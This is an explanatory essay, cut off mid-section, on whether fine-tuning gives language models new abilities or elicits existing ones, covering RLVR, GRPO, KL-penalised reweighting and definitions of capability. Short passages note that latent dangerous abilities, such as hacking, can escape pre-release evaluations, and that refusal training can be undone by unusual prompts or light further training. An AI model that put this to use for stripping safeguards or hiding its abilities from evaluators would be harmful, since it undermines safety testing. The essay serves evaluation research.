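# Does fine-tuning give a language model new abilities or change which existing ones it uses, and how can one tell?

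## What fine-tuning does and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of selected material so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Fine-tuning often raises a model's test scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the fine-tuned model has gained an ability that the original lacked or just makes more frequent use of one that the original already had.

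### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, as Lambert sets out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025):

$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

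This is the case of a passage of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $P(b\mid a)$ is the probability that $b$ comes next after $a$. The model computes these probabilities with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network (usually billions of them). To write an answer, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up the model's output distribution.

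One sampling setting, the temperature $T$, makes the token probabilities more or less even. The program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so any score reflects both the model and its sampling settings.

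Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets the model's weights and produces the base model. At each step, the training program checks how probable the model made the token that actually came next, calculates how changing each weight would make that token more probable, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. Predicting varied text well requires a good deal of knowledge of grammar, facts and methods, which the model learns during this process.

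A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but a strict grader might have marked only the second response right.

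### How later training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training rule as pre-training but applies it to prompts paired with example answers. Each update makes the tokens of the example answer more probable.

In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and training then raises the probability of answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the choices without a reward model, widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers relative to the gap in the starting model.

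Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and used the method as the last stage, after SFT and preference training. In the paper's largest model, preference training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 30.4% to 49.8%, while accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. RLVR then raised MATH accuracy to 67.3%.

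*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives the mechanics of RLVR in detail. To make the model R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT beforehand. For each question the system sampled 16 answers at temperature 1. Each answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, and another if it kept to the required format. The system then scored each answer $i$ against the rest of its group:

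$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. Take correctness alone, and suppose 2 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The update makes the tokens of the first kind more probable and those of the second kind less so. A small KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, holds the changes back.

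If all 16 answers are wrong, the correctness reward doesn't favour any of them, so it gives no training signal. When a base model solves a problem in 11% of attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain at least one right answer, so training can usually reinforce correct answers from the first step. When the base model never solves the problem, progress has to come from another source, perhaps training on related problems.

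Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on answers that a stronger model wrote, which may include solutions that the model being trained would practically never have produced itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's way of reasoning on to smaller models, fine-tuning some of them on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. DeepSeek reports that these models did better than its attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning.

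Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of a training method doesn't settle whether it adds new abilities. They reject the division in which SFT imitates and reinforcement learning discovers, as well as the one, suggested by the DeepSeek example, in which distillation teaches and reinforcement learning only selects. SFT can train a model on its own answers after a checker has removed the wrong ones, so that little comes from outside the model. Reinforcement learning can be combined with search or tools that lead the model to solutions it would rarely reach through ordinary sampling.

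### One gain, two explanations

A base model might solve a certain type of maths problem in about 11% of attempts, and a fine-tuned version in 73%. These figures are illustrative, but jumps of this size do happen. During training, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

The first explanation, elicitation, is that the base model could already solve this type of problem, and fine-tuning made it do so most of the time. Before fine-tuning, it chose a sound method and carried it out correctly in roughly one attempt in nine. In the others, it started with a worse method, made an arithmetic mistake or drifted into unrelated text.

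The second explanation is that fine-tuning gave the model a new ability. On this account, the problems require a step that the base model could not carry out in any reasonable number of samples. Its 11% came from easier problems of the type or from lucky guesses, and training added the missing step. A real gain can have both causes.

The size of the jump in success rate is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning added a new ability. Suppose a solution runs to 440 tokens and a single bad token ruins it. A model that picks an acceptable token 99.5% of the time then succeeds in about 11% of attempts, while one that picks an acceptable token 99.93% of the time succeeds in about 73%. This calculation is crude, since models sometimes recover from a slip, but a change of less than half a percentage point per token can be enough to take a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Conversely, a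 gain from 0% to 3% on much harder problems might involve something the base model could not do.

### Where the question came from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known early form of the argument, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for the later training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

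The LIMA paper tested this idea by fine-tuning a LLaMa model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from online forums and similar sites and 250 written by hand. Human judges compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These results were remarkable for so little data. But the judges chose the response they preferred, and readers can prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong.

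Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that the model whose answers a judge prefers can be much less accurate. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But a judging model given LIMA's comparison prompt preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. They also found that formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew.

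That is good evidence against the corollary, at least for mathematics, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. More examples might build missing reasoning or make existing but unreliable reasoning reliable, and the error counts would look the same either way. Part of the problem is how the hypothesis is worded, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a measurable version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

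Reasoning models raised the question again, more sharply, in 2025. These models write a long chain of thought before the final answer, and R1-Zero's chains came to include checking and backtracking. Its training included no worked solutions, and the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. So either the base model already had these habits to some degree, or the model discovered them during training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes them as emerging through reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether they were new, and concluded from repeated sampling that the RLVR methods of the time mostly drew on what the base models could already do.

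Lambert's textbook supports parts of both views. He describes later training as drawing out the base model's potential, and compares the base model to the chassis that a Formula 1 team spends a season improving. He also calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning can teach a base model to write out long reasoning and score higher on many tests. These positions are compatible because training can change much more than style while still working with abilities the model already had.

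### Why the answer matters

Suppose the task in the running example were breaking into computer systems. An evaluator tests the model before its developer publishes the weights, measures 11%, and reports that it cannot do the task reliably. If the ability is missing, anyone who wants the model to have it must supply it through expert data or a stronger model. If the ability is latent, meaning present but seldom shown, a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring it out, and the developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, draws the same contrast between the two risks and reports that a single training example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. An evaluator who mistakes a latent ability for a missing one therefore understates the danger, possibly by a lot.

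The answer affects how developers should spend their money. If later training only draws out abilities gained in pre-training, the base model limits what later training can achieve, and a developer who wants a more capable model should pay for better pre-training. If reinforcement learning builds new abilities, spending more on it could keep improving the model. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pre-train the base model. That share is growing across the field. Lambert expects his view that later training elicits existing abilities to hold mainly for lighter training, and less well for frontier models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

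### The tests

A verdict needs a definition of "new ability" first, since almost any text has some tiny probability under the base model. It also needs an account of how much reweighting alone, which raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, can change a model's behaviour. A related idea is that fine-tuning selects among the kinds of author or solution method that the base model can already imitate. The tests then come in this order:

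1. Sample many answers from both models, and see whether the base model, given enough attempts, also solves what the fine-tuned model solves.
2. Leave the base model's weights alone and try to get the fine-tuned behaviour out of it by other means, such as prompts, a different way of sampling, or steering vectors (fixed directions added to its internal activations).
3. Measure how much information the training had to supply to produce the gain.
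4. Compare the internal mechanisms that the two models use for the task.
5. Try all of these on models whose training history the experimenters know, to find out how often each test gives the wrong verdict.

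## What would count as a new ability

Fine-tuning adds an ability only if the base model lacked it, and researchers apply several standards for what a base model can already do. Some of these standards settle the question before anyone runs an experiment. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that people in machine learning often talk about capabilities but rarely examine the notion.

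### Any probability above zero

By the simplest standard, a base model can produce an answer if it gives that answer any probability above zero. These answers make up the support of the model's output distribution. Fine-tuning would then add something new only if it raised an answer's probability from zero.

That never happens in an ordinary language model. The network first computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

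$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. The model's support, the set of texts it has a nonzero chance of producing, therefore contains every text short enough for it to write, including a correct solution to any problem that has one of that length. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can make an answer easy to obtain when sampling would almost never have produced it before, without changing the support.

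Some sampling programs cut off the least likely tokens, which gives them a probability of zero. But then the support (the set of outputs with nonzero probability) depends on the cutoff, and someone could "add" abilities by loosening it without training the model.

Harding and Sharadin show how weak this standard is with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its probability of writing a particular 440-token solution would be $10^{-2200}$. UNIFORM has every solution to every problem in its support, yet hardly anyone would say it can do mathematics.

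### Within reach of a budget

Li and Liu replace strict support with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice under limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call a gain "elicitation" if training reweights behaviours inside this set, and "creation" if training changes the set itself.

Wu and colleagues give a version of the idea that one can measure. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that one sampled answer to question $x$ passes the check. The accessible questions are those where this probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

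$$A_\epsilon=\{x : s(x)>\epsilon\}$$

The number of samples limits how low a threshold anyone can test. A model with success rate $s$ has a $1-(1-s)^n$ chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ independent samples, so successes much rarer than one in $n$ usually go unseen. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate on a problem is below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, which doesn't rule out that the model can solve it.

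Li and Liu divide fine-tuning into four regimes, according to how far the target behaviour lies from what the base model ordinarily does.

In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and the training data clearly shows that behaviour. Much instruction following, formatting and style falls into this category. For example, Llama 3.1 405B Base already named the right president, so fine-tuning only had to make it stop after giving the name.

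Tail reweighting applies when the base model rarely succeeds but does succeed if sampled enough. Wu and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights before and after a long run of RLVR on hard graph-colouring puzzles. Each puzzle requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On the first attempt, the base model solved 12% of the puzzles and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. Someone who saw only the first-attempt scores could easily conclude that training had taught the model to colour graphs.

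Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviours that depend on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, such as long tool use or programs developed through many partial versions. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would then produce a complete solution about once in ten billion samples. If a checker can recognise and keep each correct step, the model needs only about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Li and Liu argue that rewarding final answers is not enough to cross such a barrier, and that the way attempts are generated must also change, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.

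In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. Taken literally, this contradicts Li and Liu's own point that a softmax almost never gives zero, so it makes more sense as a limit, where the probability is too small for any budget to matter. A clear example is a random 20-digit account number created after pre-training ended. The model could guess it with probability $10^{-20}$, but in practice someone has to supply it.

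### The verdict moves with the budget

One objection to this definition is that evaluators can choose the answer by choosing how many samples to draw. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 samples and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. If fine-tuning then raises the success rate to 73%, the gain looks like a new ability with 16 samples and like elicitation of an existing one with 8,192, although the two models are the same in both cases.

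Reweighting alone can also change which questions are accessible. Wu and colleagues prove that if training multiplies the probability of all correct answers to a question by the same factor, a question that was just below the threshold can move above it. By Li and Liu's definition this is creation, because the accessible set grew, but training only reweighted the answers, which they treat as the mark of elicitation. The two parts of their definition therefore conflict at the threshold, where most of the disputed cases are.

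Search is also a problem, because Li and Liu count it both among the budgets that determine what the base model can reach and among the methods by which training can extend that reach. In the ten-step example, the base model with a step checker finds the solution in about a hundred tries. Whether a model trained on those solutions has gained an ability therefore depends on whether the base model is allowed to use the checker.

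Li and Liu concede much of this. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept that has no unique estimator and is relative to a base model, a sampling method, a check and an amount of computing. I don't think this makes the concept useless, but a claim that the base model can't do something is incomplete unless it states how much computing is allowed.

The purpose of the question can often supply a sampling budget. A developer planning RLVR with 16 samples per problem needs to know whether those samples will include successes. Someone assessing misuse needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make, and whether the attacker could tell which had worked. Some verdicts hold across a wide range of budgets. The graph-colouring gain would count as creation under few reasonable budgets, and the account number would count as elicitation under none.

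### Competence and performance

Limiting the number of attempts still doesn't separate skill from luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 99.97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. A test that checks only the final number would therefore count all of AIME as problems the program can solve.

The distinction between competence and performance in linguistics helps here. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. Harding and Sharadin trace the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language. An observer who never gives her a reason to use the other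 will underestimate what she knows.

Language models show a similar gap. The same weights can score very differently if you change the prompt, the sampling method or even how text is split into tokens. Park, Okawa and colleagues point to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where models did poorly on several tasks until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

They also produced the gap in a controlled experiment with small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which were missing from the training data. The researchers could get the right picture by altering the model's internal representations well before the ordinary request worked. By their definition, which doesn't depend on how anyone prompts the model, it already had the capability at that point. These were toy models,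 and the researchers offer the general claim only as a hypothesis. It is also unclear how much an intervention can contribute before the success belongs partly to whoever designed it.

So neither a good score nor a poor one proves whether a model has the competence being tested. We still need to specify which performances count as evidence.

### Whether the model would succeed if it tried

Harding and Sharadin reach their definition of an ability by revising simpler ones. One success is not enough, since UNIFORM could succeed by chance. Requiring reliable success under one fixed prompt is too strict, since a different prompt might bring out the ability. They then consider the standard they think most practitioners use, which is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions.

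This fails because a model can reliably give right answers without doing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model can answer correctly without adding the numbers. Real tests have the same weakness. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored highly on judging whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where those shortcuts gave wrong answers.

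Their own proposal adds that the output must be correct when the model is aiming at the task. A model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct across examples when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, and say their proposal doesn't depend on whether the word is apt.

The word needs this thin meaning for a base model, which might respond to a sum by writing three more, as if completing a worksheet. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test. If the output is directed at addition, it should change when a 23 in the sum becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and measures how often the rest are right, which gives weaker evidence when fewer outputs remain.

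This separates two cases that a raw score runs together. Leaving lucky hits aside,

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

The base model discussed earlier solved 11% of problems before fine-tuning and 73% after. It may have attempted only 15% of the problems and solved 73% of those, which comes to 11% overall. In that case, fine-tuning only had to make it attempt every problem. Or it may have attempted every problem and solved 11%, in which case fine-tuning made its attempts better. Harding and Sharadin draw the same distinction between prompting methods. Worked examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the task, while a request to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

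They think RLHF mostly changes the first factor. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech still has the ability to write it, since unusual prompts or a little further training get the model to write it again. They add that when a small amount of fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

The test works well for addition but less well for long problems. A model that has only partly grasped a method may make a different mistake each time, so its answer may change when the question is reworded. A strict evaluator would then dismiss many failed attempts as non-attempts and overestimate the model's competence. The result also depends on how one describes the task. A model that starts with an approach that can't work has tried and failed to solve the problem, but it hasn't tried the method that would have worked.

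A deeper difficulty arises when a model never attempts the task under any prompt. Even if it would succeed if it tried, it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Philosophers have known this kind of counterexample since the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin say they could respond by requiring that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that carry out the action. That again raises the question of how much probability is enough, so the conditional account also needs a budget. It does add a reason to look at how the successes came about before counting them.

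### A ladder of claims

"New ability" can mean several things even once the budget is fixed. It helps to sort the claims by what they imply the base model lacked:

1. More often: the base model already produced this kind of solution within the budget, and fine-tuning made it more frequent or more reliable.
2. Recombination: the base model had each of the component skills but didn't put them together in this way within the budget.
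3. New mechanism: the fine-tuned network carries out an internal computation that the base network didn't.
4. New information: training supplied facts or methods that the base model's weights didn't contain.

The order is only rough. A model could learn a new account number using the same mechanism it uses to recall any other number, so it would have new information without a new mechanism. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

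Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide a clean example of "more often" in *Select and Improve*. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in a system of eleven numbers written as arbitrary symbols, so that ordinary arithmetic habits would help less. Some problems required applying a series of steps to a number, and others required finding the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of the model on solutions that worked forwards, some on solutions that worked backwards, and some on a random mixture. All three kinds scored about 80% on short problems. The mixed copies made errors partly because they often used the less suitable method.

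The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. The mixed copies rose to at least 95% on both types, while the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The mixed copies already had both methods before reinforcement learning, and most of their gain came from matching each problem to the right method, although they also made fewer mistakes within a method.

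Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something closer to recombination in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree and treated its branches, which are smaller calculations, as reusable skills. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, and problems whose solutions had tree shapes missing from training. They learned solutions that split the work evenly first, and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones.

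Whether an ability is new or a recombination of existing ones depends on the size of the parts. Every computer program recombines a few basic operations, so nothing is new if the parts are small enough, whereas every unfamiliar type of problem requires a new skill if they are large enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) deals with this by defining skills as reusable primitives and graphing how they depend on one another. An evaluator who names the parts beforehand can check that the base model has each of them, and can't redefine them afterward to suit the result.

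Claims about mechanisms need evidence from inside the network. A model that has memorised a table of sums and one that adds by carrying digits can give identical answers on every sum in the table. Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural test can't separate abilities that always produce the same behaviour. Claims about new information need some measure of what the training data supplied.

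Many disagreements arise because people are making claims at different levels of this ladder. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports results from training on problems made by joining existing ones. On test problems with three levels of joining, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69.4% after training on two-level problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. The paper attributes the gain to recombining skills, and suggests that such training may encourage "the acquisition of new skills". Krishnamurthy and colleagues class the ability to chain more steps together as an improvement of existing patterns, and conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't create entirely new behaviours. Both descriptions could be true of the same model, although they sound opposed.

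Whether an ability counts as new matters less to someone worried about misuse. A model might be able to find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and move through a network, yet never do all three in sequence. Suppose fine-tuning makes it do so. A researcher studying where knowledge comes from may reasonably say that fine-tuning added no new knowledge, but the network's owner still faces an attack that the base model would not have carried out.

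Some of the disagreement is still about facts, namely whether reinforcement learning can find a solution method that is absent from the base model's samples. The forward-only copies in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment would have earned more reward by discovering backward reasoning, but their scores on the problems that needed it barely changed. However, these were small models trained for at most 1,000 steps, with a KL penalty and updates confined to a small set of added weights. These training conditions would tend to keep a model close to where it started, so the result is only weak evidence about much longer training of larger models.

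## How far reweighting alone can change a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour a great deal even if it only raised the probability of well-rewarded answers and lowered the probability of the rest. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the best result that this reweighting could achieve. According to the formula, a correct solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts can become the one that the fine-tuned model writes most of the time.

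### The formula and its Bayesian reading

For a prompt $x$, let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives the answer $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. A checker or reward model assigns each answer a reward $R(x,y)$. Training with a KL penalty looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

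The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. The second is the cost of moving away from the base model, where

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows when the fine-tuned model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

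The best possible $q$ is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes one step. Solving the formula for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

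$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, so the result isn't limited to single answers.

Under the formula, any answer that has zero probability in the base model still has zero probability in the optimal model. The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with the same reward. If all correct solutions earn the same reward and the base model wrote nine by algebra for every one by geometry, the optimal model does too.

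Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief given evidence. The base model's distribution is the prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In one example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimum is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

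The same interpretation applies when the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Lowering $\beta$ towards zero removes the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in the same proportions as in the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalty as setting the strength of the update, with a very weak penalty equivalent to treating the evidence as certain and a strong one changing the model's behaviour only modestly.

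### From one in ten thousand to two in three

Suppose the base model uses a correct method in 1 of 10,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\beta=0.1$. The factor for a correct answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the factor for a wrong answer is 1. The optimal success rate is therefore

$$\frac{0.0001\times 22{,}026}{0.0001\times 22{,}026+0.9999\times 1}\approx 0.69$$

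The model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding in 69% of attempts, yet the base model could have written every correct solution it produces. A jump in score is therefore no evidence of a new ability. The rise from 11% to 73% in the running example multiplies the odds of success by only about 22, a thousandth of what the formula allows at this $\beta$.

The outcome depends heavily on the penalty:

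| Base success rate | Optimum at $\beta=0.2$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

Li and Liu use the formula to explain why behaviour can change suddenly. A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their base probabilities. Near that point, a slightly weaker penalty can make the rare answer the model's usual one. Reweighting alone can therefore produce an abrupt improvement that may look like a new ability.

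GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, favours rare successes even more. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. The gap is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 100 when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. By the equations in Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model that starts with a success rate of one in 10,000 on a problem would end up solving it almost 100% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

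Real training achieved much less. Mroueh trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on the GSM8K word problems, also with $\beta=0.1$. One pass through the training questions raised average success on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation, and a short training run may not come close to it. Mroueh also followed a few test questions individually, and those that the original model never solved barely improved. That fits the theory, although 50 samples per question can't show that a success rate was exactly zero.

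### Small changes over many steps

As with the 440-token solution in the first section, small gains in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the model performs each one independently with reliability $s$, and any mistake ruins the result. The success rate is $s^{200}$:

- At 95% reliability per step, the model completes the task about 0.0035% of the time.
- At 99%, it completes the task about 13% of the time.
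- At 99.9%, it completes the task about 82% of the time.

The reweighting formula can produce a change of this kind. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) writes the optimum one step at a time. At each point, the base model's probability for the next step gets multiplied by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where

$$Q=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over all the ways the base model might finish from there. $Q$ is high when the base model has a good chance of finishing correctly, so the formula gives more weight to steps that keep this chance high.

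For the 200-step task at 95% reliability, with $\beta=0.1$, the optimum raises overall success from 0.0035% to about 44%. The first step's reliability rises only from 95% to about 97%, since the base model would probably fail later anyway. The last step becomes almost perfectly reliable, because a mistake there would ruin an otherwise complete solution. The geometric mean of the per-step reliabilities is about 99.6%.

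This can reasonably be called "more often" on the previous section's ladder of claims, because the base model already gets each step right 19 times in 20 and would complete the whole task about once in 28,500 attempts. Training has made a rare run of correct steps common, which Li and Liu would call tail reweighting.

There is also a case for placing it higher. The base model would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 1,000 attempts, so in practice the task has gone from impossible to routine. The trained model might reach 99.9% per-step reliability by making fewer mistakes, or it might still make a mistake in 5% of steps but repair 98% of them, which also leaves 0.1% of steps wrong. The second would be a recombination of existing skills if the base model could already check its work when asked. Otherwise, training may have built a new mechanism.

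The overall score doesn't distinguish between these accounts, but an evaluator can learn more by giving the base model correct partial solutions and testing its next step. If it succeeds about 95% of the time from every starting point, "more often" is a fair description. If it averages 95% but always fails at one kind of step, the average is misleading, because its success rate on the whole task is close to zero. In that case, training must have supplied the missing step.

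### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula adjusts each answer to each prompt separately, as if the model were a table with an entry for every prompt and answer. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Korbak and colleagues note that the model's weights may not be able to represent the ideal distribution.

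Shared weights are also why training helps with unseen problems. Mroueh's model improved on test questions it had never been rewarded on. Applying the formula to the training questions doesn't predict this improvement. We could describe it as reweighting too by imagining a reward for every test answer, but that wouldn't explain how training on other questions produced it. The model might have learned to apply arithmetic it already knew more reliably, or it might have learned a procedure that works across many problems.

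Many training recipes also weaken or drop the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues treat it as optional in RLVR, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, set it to zero in their experiments. Without the penalty, the objective no longer rewards the model for preserving the base model's variety. Korbak and colleagues show that the best strategy is then to put all the probability on the highest-reward answer, or to divide it in any proportion among several if they tie. In practice, the correct answers that the model already gives most often receive more reinforcement during training, so they tend to crowd out the others.

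Other recipes keep the penalty but change the reference model it is measured against. ProRL, the long training run behind the graph-colouring result, periodically replaces that model with a more recent version of the model in training. If the penalty stays at $\beta=0.1$ and each round reaches its optimum, a method with a base probability of 1 in 100 million rises to about 0.02% in the first round and 83% in the second. Each round only reweights, but together they make common a method that would still be rare after one round.

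*Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base. A short run with small updates may therefore stay close to the base model without any penalty. Evaluators should measure how far the output distribution has moved, because they can't infer this from the training objective alone.

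Supervised fine-tuning raises a different difficulty, because the example answers can come from outside the model. Li and Liu show that one can still write the result in the same form by choosing the reward to be

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

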